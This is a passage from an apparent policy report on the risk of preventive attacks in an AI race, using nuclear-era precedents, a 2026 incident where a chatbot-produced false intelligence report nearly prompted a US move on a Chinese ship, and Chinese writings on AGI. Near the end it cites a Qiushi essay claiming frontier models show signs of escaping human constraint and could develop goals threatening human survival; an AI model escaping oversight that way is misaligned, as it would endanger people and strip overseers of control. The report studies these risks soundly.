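Japanese leaders could gamble on a limited war in 1941 because the worst outcome seemed distant and uncertain, and no enemy could have destroyed Tokyo in the first half hour. The oil embargo also gave them a deadline, which they could calculate from their remaining oil. A state trailing in AI could not calculate a deadline this way, although new restrictions on its chip supply might create a somewhat similar one.

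In 1991 Iraq fired missiles at Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, though it presumably knew that Israel had nuclear weapons. The missiles landed nowhere near the target. Saddam Hussein was already under attack by a large coalition and wanted to draw Israel into the war, so this was hardly a preventive attack. But it shows that a nuclear arsenal doesn't protect everything its owner has. In the four-day conflict of May 2025, India bombed targets deep inside Pakistan. Perry World House notes how rare such fighting between nuclear powers is. The fighting stopped without either side using nuclear weapons, and that outcome might give too much encouragement to a government considering a limited strike on data centres.

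### From nuclear programmes to AI

RAND's *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Mueller, applies this history directly to AI. It classifies what a state might do if a rival seemed about to win the race, or if the state had won and others were challenging its lead. It focuses mostly on preventive action. In his later chapter, Mueller lists possible methods, including military strikes, cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination, coercive threats and information warfare. States have used or considered nearly all of them against nuclear programmes.

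Mueller also sorts the powers that enthusiasts expect AGI to provide into four categories:

- Offensive military and cyber power that no other state could defend against.
- Strategic defences that would stop even a large nuclear attack.
- Explosive economic growth that would shift the distribution of power.
- Control over information good enough to manipulate a rival's political system.

History provides some guide to three of these. Nuclear programmes threatened rivals with a new offensive weapon. Germany feared Russia's economic growth, but growth tends to shift power slowly, with no obvious moment to attack. The Soviet Union objected strongly to American plans for missile defence in the 1980s but responded with diplomacy and countermeasures. The fourth has no real precedent, and a government that feared for its hold on power at home might react to it more violently than to the other three.

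Mueller thinks uncertainty about AGI could either make the danger seem overwhelming or discourage leaders from taking large risks over something so unclear. Both reactions appear in the nuclear cases. The United States held back in 1964 partly because it doubted what an attack would achieve. Israel attacked in 2025 despite doubt about whether Iran was building a bomb, because its leaders thought the risk of being wrong was too great. The difference probably had less to do with the quality of the intelligence than with how much each government thought it could lose and how bad it expected the consequences of attacking to be.

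A nuclear programme is in some ways an easier target than an AI programme. Making a bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, so an attacker can look for a reactor or an enrichment plant. Even so, Fuhrmann listed six Iranian sites that an attacker would probably have to destroy to set the programme back much. American AI runs at far more than six sites, and it also depends on software and people's knowledge. China would have to do to the United States roughly what the United States and Israel failed to do to Iran, and the United States could destroy China in return.

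AI may be a more tempting target than nuclear facilities in other respects. A burning data centre releases no radioactive fallout. A protocol to the Geneva Conventions has a specific rule against attacking nuclear power plants, but no special rule covers data centres. Israel bombed a civilian reactor that inspectors were monitoring, and Iraq bombed a power station. These attacks count against the view of Rendall and colleagues, who find it hard to imagine a state going to war over activity that looks harmless.

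Governments knew who would control a rival's bomb, but a private company might be the first to build AGI. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders may doubt the US government's ability to control and use what an American laboratory has built. This doubt could calm them, since a capability the US government can't use is less of a threat, but it could also make American promises of restraint less credible.

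States considering an attack have often looked for a partner. The United States approached the Soviet Union about China in 1963, and the Soviet Union sounded out the United States about China in 1969 and about South Africa in the 1970s. India considered attacking Pakistan together with Israel. Libya wanted Iraqi or Soviet help to strike Dimona after the Osiraq raid. Most of these approaches were refused or drew little interest, and none led to an attack. The main exception is Israel, which asked Bush to act in 2007 and then went ahead alone.

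A great power that asks another to join an attack is probably looking for political cover more than military help, and a refusal gives it a reason to reconsider. In an attack on a rival's AI projects, the obvious partners are China and Russia. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it can't otherwise compete. If so, Moscow might give a Chinese government that sounded it out the encouragement it didn't give Kennedy.

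### Missing cases

No nuclear-armed state has ever carried out a preventive attack on another nuclear-armed state's strategic programme. The theorist Kenneth Waltz thought such strikes hard to imagine, and the record so far supports his view, but it is short. The clearest cases in which one nuclear power seriously considered attacking another to stop it growing stronger are the United States after 1949 and the Soviet Union in 1969. If the chance of attack had been 50 per cent each time, there would still have been a one in four chance of no attack in either case. Adding the Cuban missile crisis as a third case would still leave a one in eight chance of no attack.

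A government that expects to be bombed if it starts a weapons programme may never start one, so its rivals never have to decide whether to attack and the case is missing from the record. The programmes in the dataset therefore belong disproportionately to governments that thought they could avoid attack or wanted the weapons too much to stop. The main competitors in AI are already racing, many for commercial reasons, so they have not been selected in the same way.

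Historians also know far more about some governments than others. The American debates are well documented because the United States declassifies many of its papers, while much of what is known about the Soviet plans of 1969 comes from hints to foreigners and a defector's memoirs. China's deliberations are even harder to study. Historians therefore know least about how the governments most likely to fall behind in AI have thought about preventive attack, and those governments may have considered it more often than outsiders know.

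Survivorship bias also affects the historical record. If one of these decisions had led to a general nuclear war, few historians might have survived to count it. Survivors will tend to find a reassuring record whether the danger was small or they were lucky, so the absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a smaller accident that leaves many witnesses.

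## Historical cases of mistaken threat perception

Most of the governments that considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme were at least right that the programme existed. Other governments have feared threats that were much smaller than they thought, or that did not exist. None of the Cold War examples ended in war, but some of what prevented war then would help little in a dispute over AI.

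### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A month later the Gaither Report, a secret study by a panel of experts, warned President Eisenhower that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. Its contents leaked, and for the next three years many Americans believed in a "missile gap", a large and growing Soviet lead in ICBMs.

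American intelligence agencies believed in it too. According to a history declassified by the US Department of Defense, they forecast that the Soviet Union would have 35 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1960 and between 140 and 200 a year later. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) give the separate forecasts that different agencies had made in 1960:

| Agency | ICBMs on launchers, mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
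|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |

The real number was four, according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*. The Air Force's forecast for 1961 was 50 times too high, and even the lowest forecast was more than 12 times too high.

The Air Force operated America's ICBMs and could expect more of them if the Soviet force looked large. The Army and Navy competed with it for money, and their forecast of Soviet strength was the lowest. The officers may well have believed their own figures, but the evidence was thin enough for each service to believe the forecast that suited its interests.

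Much of the error came from reasoning about what the Soviet Union could build. The agencies admitted in a 1961 paper, published by the US State Department, that they had assumed the Soviet Union had been steadily deploying its first ICBM for several years. That missile was huge, slow to fuel and very hard to hide, so Soviet leaders built only a handful and waited for a better one.

Nikita Khrushchev made the error worse by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The bluff gave him prestige and some leverage over Berlin at almost no cost, and it also misled intelligence officials. By September 1961 American agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The head of Air Force intelligence still thought there were about 50. In the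 fuller text, in the US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), he argued, among other things, that the Soviet Union had probably deployed many of the missiles because they had done well in tests, and that its aggressive foreign policy showed it must have a substantial force.

The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* describes how alarm about Sputnik and the Gaither Report also helped the Democrats who wanted to be president in 1960, and says John F. Kennedy consistently misdescribed the trend. Day rejects the popular story that Kennedy believed in the gap until he took office. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* includes a secret recording in which McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, calls the gap a myth that did great harm.

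Bird explains in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that better technology eventually settled the question. U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union without finding deployed missiles, and in April 1960 a group of analysts from several agencies concluded that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational site. From August 1960, satellites could photograph far more of the country.

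For those four years the United States, a nuclear power, wrongly believed that it was about to fall behind in a decisive technology, and it responded by racing to build up its forces. It kept a third of its bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes, hurried missile submarines into service and ordered more ICBMs, eventually putting 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos. It was richer than the Soviet Union and had many more bombers, so falling a few years behind in missiles would not have left it helpless. Eisenhower had also seen the U-2 photographs and doubted the gap, though he could not explain why in public without revealing the flights. A state trailing in AI might lack both a large margin of safety and a leader with private evidence that the threat is exaggerated.

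The agencies then made the opposite mistake. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* acknowledges that the agency's forecasts in the 1960s underestimated how much the Soviet leadership would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. Wohlstetter (1974) complained that everyone remembered the missile gap, which lasted about three years, even though the underestimates that followed lasted far longer. Underestimating a rival doesn't provoke an attack at the time, but it can make the eventual discovery of the rival's strength much more alarming.

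### Reagan's missile defence plan

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His plan, the Strategic Defense Initiative, soon nicknamed Star Wars, was to destroy Soviet missiles in flight with lasers, particle beams and interceptors, many of them in space. It is the closest precedent for AI as a threat to deterrence, because one nuclear power publicly promised a technology that would take away the other's ability to retaliate.

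The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, replied in *Pravda* four days later. He said that the plan might look defensive to a layman, but that the United States was still improving its offensive weapons and wanted to be able to strike first without suffering retaliation. He called the plan an attempt to disarm the Soviet Union. Reagan seems to have sincerely wanted to protect people, but a Soviet general could hardly risk his country's safety on that assumption.

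At their summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Ronald Reagan offered to share missile defence technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev told him that he could not take the offer seriously, since the United States would not even share milking machines. His reply illustrates the commitment problem. The two men had discussed getting rid of all their nuclear weapons, the deepest cuts the superpowers ever considered. The missile defence system did not exist, but the talks failed over whether the United States would keep the research inside laboratories.

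Most American physicists outside the Strategic Defense Initiative doubted that its missile shield would work. In 1987 an American Physical Society panel judged that it would take a decade or more just to find out whether beam weapons were feasible. The United States spent around $30 billion on the programme in ten years and never deployed the shield.

Some of the evidence that reached Moscow may have been deliberately misleading. The US General Accounting Office found in 1994 that the Pentagon had planned to deceive the Soviet Union about an interceptor it began testing in the early 1980s. Explosives on the target would make a near miss look like a hit. The interceptor missed by too much for the trick to be worth using, and the Pentagon dropped the idea before a successful test in 1984. A state that leads in AI could also have reason to exaggerate its capabilities, to make a rival give up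 or waste money, but the exaggeration might instead frighten the rival into attacking.

There is no good evidence that Soviet leaders considered attacking to stop the American missile-defence programme. They had close to 10,000 warheads that could reach the United States, and any shield was obviously many years away. A group led by the physicists Yevgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev also advised that the Soviet Union could defeat a space-based defence with countermeasures costing a small fraction as much. Pavel Podvig, who studied official Soviet papers for *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), found that the Soviet Union soon turned to better missiles and anti-satellite weapons instead of trying to match the American effort.

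Andrei Sakharov, the dissident physicist who had helped to build the Soviet hydrogen bomb, argued in February 1987 that his government should stop making arms cuts conditional on American restraint in missile defence. Later that month Gorbachev dropped the condition for medium-range missiles, and by the end of the year he and Reagan had signed a treaty abolishing them. Gorbachev had other motives too, but his experts had told him that American missile defences could be beaten, which must have made the decision easier.

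A state trailing in AI could take some comfort from this case, because the technology that frightened Soviet leaders came to very little. But those leaders had years to learn that. The United States would have had to put hundreds or thousands of objects into orbit before its missile shield could threaten anyone, whereas a large advance in AI might happen inside existing buildings.

### RYAN and Able Archer 83

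Andropov had feared an American first strike since before Reagan's speech. In May 1981, when he still ran the KGB, he told its officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. He launched a worldwide programme, known as RYAN from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack", to detect the preparations.

Much of what is known about RYAN comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. Moscow told its officers to watch for signs such as lights burning late in government offices, unusual activity at blood banks and the movements of senior officials. According to Gordievsky, most of his colleagues didn't believe that an attack was coming. They reported the signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow took the reports as evidence that it had been right to ask. Officers told to search for hostile signs will find some, since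 a government ministry always has a few lights on at night. This is one way the spirals Jervis described can continue without any new hostility.

RYAN also included a computer model that compared the strength of the two superpowers using some 40,000 pieces of data, according to a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The model set American power at 100. Soviet officials felt safe if their own country scored 60 or more, and considered a score under 40 dangerous. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45. If this account is right, the Soviet Union tried to measure how far behind it could safely fall, came close to the level it considered dangerous, and still did not attack.

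In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very poor. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and the United States was about to deploy missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. The exercise included new message formats and a simulated move to the highest alert level. Some Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and the KGB wrongly told its stations that American bases had done the same.

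Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who headed US Air Force intelligence in Europe, noticed the Soviet activity and advised against raising the American alert level, without knowing how worried the Soviets might be. The 1990 review judged that the exercise might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger", and called Perroots's decision fortunate but ill-informed.

However, American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war and were mostly trying to influence Western opinion. Drawing on Warsaw Pact archives, Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet commanders knew Able Archer was an exercise and monitored it as one, and that RYAN was barely functioning at the time. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then one of the most senior Soviet officers, later told an interviewer that he didn't remember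 the exercise.

The popular claim that a training exercise nearly caused a nuclear war is probably exaggerated. Nobody has found a document showing that Soviet leaders expected an attack that week, and alerting some aircraft is a sensible precaution when a rival rehearses nuclear war nearby. But if real weapons were loaded as the 1990 review describes, that was more than propaganda. After more than 40 years, with defectors, archives and surviving witnesses to draw on, historians still disagree about how frightened the Soviet government was, and officials trying to judge this during a crisis would have perhaps a few hours.

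American leaders had also made a mistake. They had found it hard to imagine that anyone could be afraid of them. In November 1983, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviet leaders seemed so paranoid about being attacked that someone ought to tell them nobody intended to do so. His public language softened the following January.

### False warnings

RYAN gathered doubtful signs over years. Missile warning systems could produce a much more precise error in seconds.

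On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Somebody had loaded a realistic training scenario into the operational computer system.

The following June, the screens again showed incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing, and bomber crews started their engines. The sensors had again detected nothing. A faulty 46-cent chip had been putting random digits into a message that normally reported zero missiles.

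On 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he later said he had been only about half sure. He didn't trust the new system, and he reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles. The system had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as rocket flames. Petrov had no power to launch anything, and his superiors might well have reached the same conclusion, so the claim that he alone saved the world is too strong.

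In both American cases, officers could check a second source of information that did not depend on the faulty part. Petrov had less evidence, because Soviet radars would not have detected real missiles until several minutes later. He relied mostly on his beliefs about how the Americans would behave, and beliefs about a rival can change.

Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm once in a thousand days. In quiet times, a leader might put the chance of a real attack on a given day at one in a million, so when the alarm sounds, the odds are still about a thousand to one that it is false. If the leader believes the rival might attack at any time and puts the daily chance at one in a thousand, the same alarm means an even chance of a real attack. An AI race that made leaders more suspicious would make every false alarm more dangerous, even if the warning systems got no worse.

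### The Chinese ship

A more recent mistake involved the US military's use of an American chatbot. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the false report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

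An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. According to CNN's account, relayed in Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, the chatbot mixed public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up the chatbot's answer in the usual format for intelligence reports and circulated it.

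Four sources told CNN the military had moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked at the intelligence more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called the operation off. CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war".

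This error shows that a false report about a nuclear threat can lead armed forces to move against a nuclear power, and that AI can now help write such a report. It is not an example of the belief that might lead a trailing state to attack, because nobody involved had misjudged how advanced China's AI was.

Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* (2026) notes that the ship's name and the exact date are not public, and CNN could not find out what the cargo really was or which chatbot the analyst had used. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific headquarters answered CNN's questions. Dozens of outlets repeated the story, all relying on the same few anonymous sources. Three senior Democratic senators have asked for investigations by inspectors general, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*.

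It is also unclear whether a boarding would have led to fighting. Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction, but that would have taken many further decisions by people on both sides. A precedent from 1993 is fairly reassuring. The United States wrongly accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and American warships followed it for weeks until an inspection in a Saudi port found nothing. China was furious, but nobody fired a shot. But China was far weaker then, it consented to the inspection, and the United States was not at war with Iran.

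The error spread so far partly because the second use of AI hid the first. Readers trust a report in the usual format because earlier reports that looked the same were sound. In 1979, officers could check the false attack on their screens against separate radars, but readers of the ship report received a single conclusion in which the chatbot had already combined its sources. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI may give leaders false confidence in this way, and recommends that they examine ordinary sensors and intelligence systems as carefully as the nuclear command network.

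People are also inclined to accept what a chatbot tells them. Wharton business school research described by Defense One (2026) found that users spend less and less time checking answers, and sometimes rely on the AI even when they know it is wrong. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, several of CNN's sources thought younger analysts were especially trusting, and some officials said the technology was adding to the pressure to produce intelligence quickly. American agencies have no single standard for verifying what these tools produce. One source told CNN that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community.

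Too much distrust would also be dangerous. A month before CNN's story, Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, warned that malign actors using simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information (Defense One, 2026). In 1979 and 1980, officers had to trust the sensors that showed no missiles. If leaders suspect that any reassuring picture or message could be fake, they may find it harder to accept that an alarm is false.

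An analyst could just as easily ask a chatbot whether a foreign laboratory was about to build a superintelligence. The chatbot's answer might be harder to disprove than a claim about a ship's cargo, which somebody can check by opening the hold.

### Why an AI lead is harder to judge than a missile count

In 1960 the Air Force and the Navy disagreed widely about the number of Soviet missiles, but a satellite photograph could show whose estimate was closer. No comparable count exists for AI capability. A laboratory can copy a model onto a thousand computers in an afternoon, and a better way of using the model can make all the copies more capable without any visible change. Even with a correct list of a rival's models, a general would not know whether they could find a submarine.

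Governments and companies use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, as a substitute, but their scores can mislead. A model may have seen the questions during training. Its score may depend heavily on how much time, computing power and software the testers give it. Once the best models all score close to 100 per cent, the test can't distinguish a small lead from an enormous one. Companies can also pick what they submit. In April 2025 Meta reached second place on LMArena, a public ranking of chatbots, with an experimental version of its Llama 4 that differed from the one people could download. A change in the testers' method can also shift a score, as happened to Kimi K3.1 Pro.

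Public tests also mostly leave out the strongest systems, which companies use internally before releasing them or never release. Suppose an American company withholds its best model for six months while its Chinese competitor releases each model immediately. If the American company's public models are seven months ahead, its real lead is 13 months. Chinese intelligence would know that the comparison left something out but not how much, and a frightened analyst could assume a lead of almost any size.

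Restrictions on access make this worse. The OECD's *CIA Director Compares Advanced AI to Digital Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reports that in June 2026 CIA director John Ratcliffe publicly compared advanced AI models to nuclear weapons, and the US government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models. There may be good reasons to keep such models from people who would misuse them, but the controls also give a rival government that hears Ratcliffe's comparison fewer chances to test whether he is right.

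The people who know most about the strongest AI models often have something to gain by making them sound more powerful. A company that says it is close to superintelligence may attract investors and talented staff. Officials who want a bigger budget can point to a rival's progress, as the US Air Force did in 1960. During the missile gap, the Americans had to decide whether to believe the Soviet leader's boasts. With AI, much of the boasting comes from companies in the leading state, and the trailing state has to judge whether their claims are marketing or evidence of a real threat.

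Companies may also play down their AI capabilities to avoid regulation, and governments may keep their projects secret, so silence is as hard to interpret as boasting. A trailing state might also repeat the Air Force's mistake of 1961 and infer hidden strength from a rival's confident behaviour. If the United States suddenly took a harder line over Taiwan because of an election, some Chinese officials might conclude instead that it had made a breakthrough in AI.

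### What a rival can see

AI is in some respects easier to monitor than Soviet missiles were, because foreign researchers can query a commercial model thousands of times, or download an open one and study it directly. Companies and universities also publish a lot of research. According to SIPRI (2026), Chinese technical journals publish analyses of American advances in fields such as swarm intelligence and the combination of human and machine intelligence.

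A state that is only months behind also has people who can judge what it sees. Velikhov and his colleagues worked on similar problems to the Americans, so they could tell Soviet leaders which American claims about lasers were plausible. Chinese AI researchers are probably in an even better position, since they have recently tried many of the same methods and know where these stop working. Their knowledge helps only if leaders ask for it and the researchers feel free to give a calming answer. The KGB officers in London doubted RYAN but kept sending the reports Moscow wanted.

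Data centres are large and use a great deal of electricity, so satellites can follow their construction. This shows analysts how much computing a rival could do, and that capacity puts a rough limit on some kinds of progress. But analysts still have to guess what the computers are doing, much as American analysts once guessed what Soviet factories were building.

Espionage can correct mistaken guesses about a rival. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, has said that he told his handlers during Able Archer that NATO was not preparing to attack. If that report reached Soviet leaders and they believed it, his spying made NATO safer. AI companies, however, will not want to tolerate spies who might steal their models, and a spy who reports that a laboratory has no secret breakthrough could have missed one.

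Disproving the missile gap took about four years, and the American and Chinese frontiers in AI are only months apart. The situation might change several times before a government corrected a similar error about AI. Some improvements in assessment could be quick, such as letting foreign experts test a model under supervision, or having two governments compare what each believes about the other.

Better information does not always calm both sides. In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that the United States knew it had far more nuclear striking power than the Soviet Union. This reassured Americans, but it also showed Khrushchev that his bluff had failed and that the Americans could probably find his few missiles. Within a year he was shipping missiles to Cuba.

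## What governments and strategists in China, Russia and the United States say

Chinese military researchers clearly worry that American AI will expose their country's nuclear missiles. It is much less clear whether anyone in Beijing expects American AGI to give the United States lasting control over China. Much of the writing about losing a race to AGI comes from Americans, whose country is ahead.

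### Chinese fears for the missiles

On 23 November 2026 the New York Times published an investigation by its chief China correspondent, Chris Buckley. He reviewed more than 100 recent studies by Chinese military and civilian researchers and interviewed experts and former American officials. According to a Taiwanese account of the investigation, *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？* (United Daily News, 聯合新聞網), Chinese experts are very wary of American plans to use AI in nuclear systems and fear that China will be slower to do the same.

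Two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing wrote that AI and other technologies could cut the time the United States needs for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026). This was a scenario, and nobody has shown that any American system works that fast.

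Faster decisions would matter most against missiles on trucks, which survive by moving. Suppose American satellites spot a launcher leaving its tunnel, the president takes 20 minutes to decide, and a missile takes another 15 to arrive. The crew has 35 minutes to drive away. If AI cuts the decision to 90 seconds, the crew has 16 and a half minutes and might still escape, because the missile's flight takes just as long. The president would also have to be willing to start a nuclear war within 90 seconds in response to a launcher's movement. But Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the Times that China fears roughly that, with the United States striking as soon as any weapon leaves its hiding place.

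Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said China has to assess whether the United States, in an extreme situation, could use AI-guided reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence to weaken Chinese retaliation. He thinks Beijing gives such risks quite a lot of weight.

The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, traces these fears in Chinese publications back to 2019, before the current models existed. It also cites a prediction in a 2025 paper from Shanghai that China will respond with missiles that are more mobile and better at getting through defences. An older study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found Chinese experts worried that American AI could overwhelm China's air defences, expose its command systems or leave it less time to react.

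CSET also found that these Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. It compared their discussions to American fears of a missile gap. Chinese analysts may be making a similar mistake if they treat systems Americans hope to build as ones that already exist.

American writers give Chinese strategists plenty of reason to worry about their nuclear forces. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, the well-known nuclear strategist Paul Bracken (2026) writes that AI combined with space sensors, hacked phones and drones can now track and destroy moving targets, including submarines and many missiles. Most technical specialists are far more doubtful, especially about submarines. But given Bracken's standing, a Chinese officer could easily take his essay for an informed admission of what the United States can do.

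Some Chinese researchers also warn against trusting AI too much. According to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*, two military institutes argued in a 2026 study that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command. Their argument applies to China's forces as much as to America's. The Rocket Force, which controls most of China's nuclear missiles, is studying how AI could help its weapons get past enemy defences. The disagreement seems to be much more about how far China should rely on AI than about whether American AI is dangerous.

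Buckley's review is good evidence that this worry is common among people who write about AI and nuclear weapons. It can't show how common the worry is in the army as a whole, since officers who feel safe have less reason to write about it. The press has misread such material before. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Some Things You Need to Know about that New York Times Article* checked the Chinese sources behind an earlier Times article about a "major shift" in nuclear doctrine and found little evidence of one. The newer findings are better supported because CSET and the Jamestown Foundation describe much the same fears.

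The review is weaker evidence of what China's leaders think. La Nouvelle Tribune notes that it contains no official statement from Beijing and doesn't show that AI can already find Chinese missiles. Xi Jinping held a meeting on military uses of AI in July 2026, which shows that he is paying attention but not that he is afraid. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. He gave the AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran as his example, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

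### What China has built

China has built about 320 missile silos in its northern deserts, and in July 2026 it test-fired a long-range missile from a submarine. Perry World House counts this as China's third missile test in the Pacific, after one in the 1980s and one in 2024. In a November 2025 white paper, the government said it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level national security requires and will not use them first. Liang (2026) contrasts this statement with an American intelligence finding that China had put missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases.

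If a third of the 320 silos held missiles, an attacker who couldn't tell which ones were full would have to hit all 320 to destroy about 107 missiles. AI could reveal which silos were full if it could track every delivery to the silo fields, but catching every one would probably be hard.

These changes began too early for fear of American AI to have caused them, though they are consistent with it. Xi started the expansion about ten years ago, and researchers had found the new silo fields in satellite photographs by 2021, before ChatGPT was released. A Carnegie Endowment (2024) report attributes the initial decision to Xi's expectation of growing tension with Washington. It finds that political considerations have become more important in Chinese nuclear policy and technical ones less important. AI is more likely a reason to continue the build-up, and the Times suggested that it could make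 China less willing to accept limits.

China may also be changing how quickly it would fire. Marshall Billingslea, an arms control envoy in Trump's first term, told the Senate in December 2025 that China was moving to launch on warning, and that this created "sort of a hair trigger", according to Lokmat Times' *US Senate sounds alarm on China's nuclear surge, AI war risks* (2025). Billingslea also thinks China intends to surpass the American arsenal, so he is not a neutral witness, but a government that doubted its silos would survive an attack would have an obvious reason to do this. Al Bayan, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, overstates the effect of the 90-second scenario when it describes it as forcing China to choose between launch on warning and the possible loss of its whole arsenal. A faster American decision wouldn't shorten the missiles' flight, so China would have about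 as much time as before between launch and impact.

### Whether Beijing fears AGI

In January 2025, *PLA Daily*, the Chinese army's official newspaper, published an article that comes close to describing a fear of AGI dominance. Its writers work at the National Defense University, which trains the army's most senior commanders. One of them, Hu Xiaofeng, held the rank of major general and designed the army's first large computer war-gaming system.

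Rong and Hu (2025), in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, expect AGI to transform war largely by speeding up science and technology. They think AGI would favour attack so strongly that striking first would become the best defence, which would create new security dilemmas and make war more likely. They add that the weaker side may get no chance to act when the two sides are very unequal. They urge readers to prepare for an enemy's surprise attack with AGI.

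This is close to the reasoning that might lead a trailing state to attack, and it comes from people with standing in the Chinese army. But Rong and Hu also warn that inexperience with AGI makes it easy to overestimate an adversary, and that AGI could make people overconfident enough to gamble. Their article appeared on page seven, in a section for military debate, and its English translator found no follow-up. Chinese military writing has since focused on practical matters, such as buying AI systems and using DeepSeek's models.

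A more authoritative text appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan's (青原, 2026) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance") says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival. It also warns that automated command systems shorten the time for military decisions, so an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict.

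The party's main journal would be unlikely to print this essay if its editors dismissed superintelligence as science fiction, as Rendall and colleagues expected many policymakers to do. Qing Yuan describes a danger to everyone and proposes international cooperation as the remedy. The essay complains about export controls, exclusive clubs and a few rich countries holding 87 per cent of large models, but it doesn't describe a rival using superintelligence to subdue China. A government that feared losing control of AI could still want to stop a rival's project, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, but the essay doesn't suggest using force.

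Analysts disagree about whether the Chinese government is trying to build AGI. Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, argues that it is, and that official plans have included AGI since 2017. The disagreement arises partly because the Chinese term in those plans can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". Rong and Hu avoid this ambiguity by writing "AGI" in English letters. Kyle Chan of RAND found that policy documents rarely mention AGI. The government's main AI plan of August 2025 sets adoption targets of 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and contains much less about frontier AI.

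Chan's view seems better supported, at least for civilian policy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who also found little sign of a state AGI project, said he couldn't see into China's defence sector. Some Chinese companies do want AGI, and DeepSeek's founder has said it is the company's goal.

Other Chinese writers are confident that their country is catching up. Zhou Li (周力, 2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From Technological Change to Global Governance"), writes that the gap at the frontier keeps narrowing, and points out that Kimi K3 came fourth among 189 models in one ranking. American evaluators are less impressed, but the Chinese belief matters more for the risk of attack, because a leader who agreed with Zhou would have little reason to start a war over being behind in AI.

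### Russia

Most English-language writing about an AGI race cites few Russian sources, which may be more because its writers rarely consult them than because Russians have said little. President Putin's best-known remark on the subject came in September 2017, when he told schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. He added that he didn't want anyone to have a monopoly and that Russia would share what it learned. Few heads of state have described AI dominance so bluntly, but he was encouraging pupils to study science, years before today's AI systems existed.

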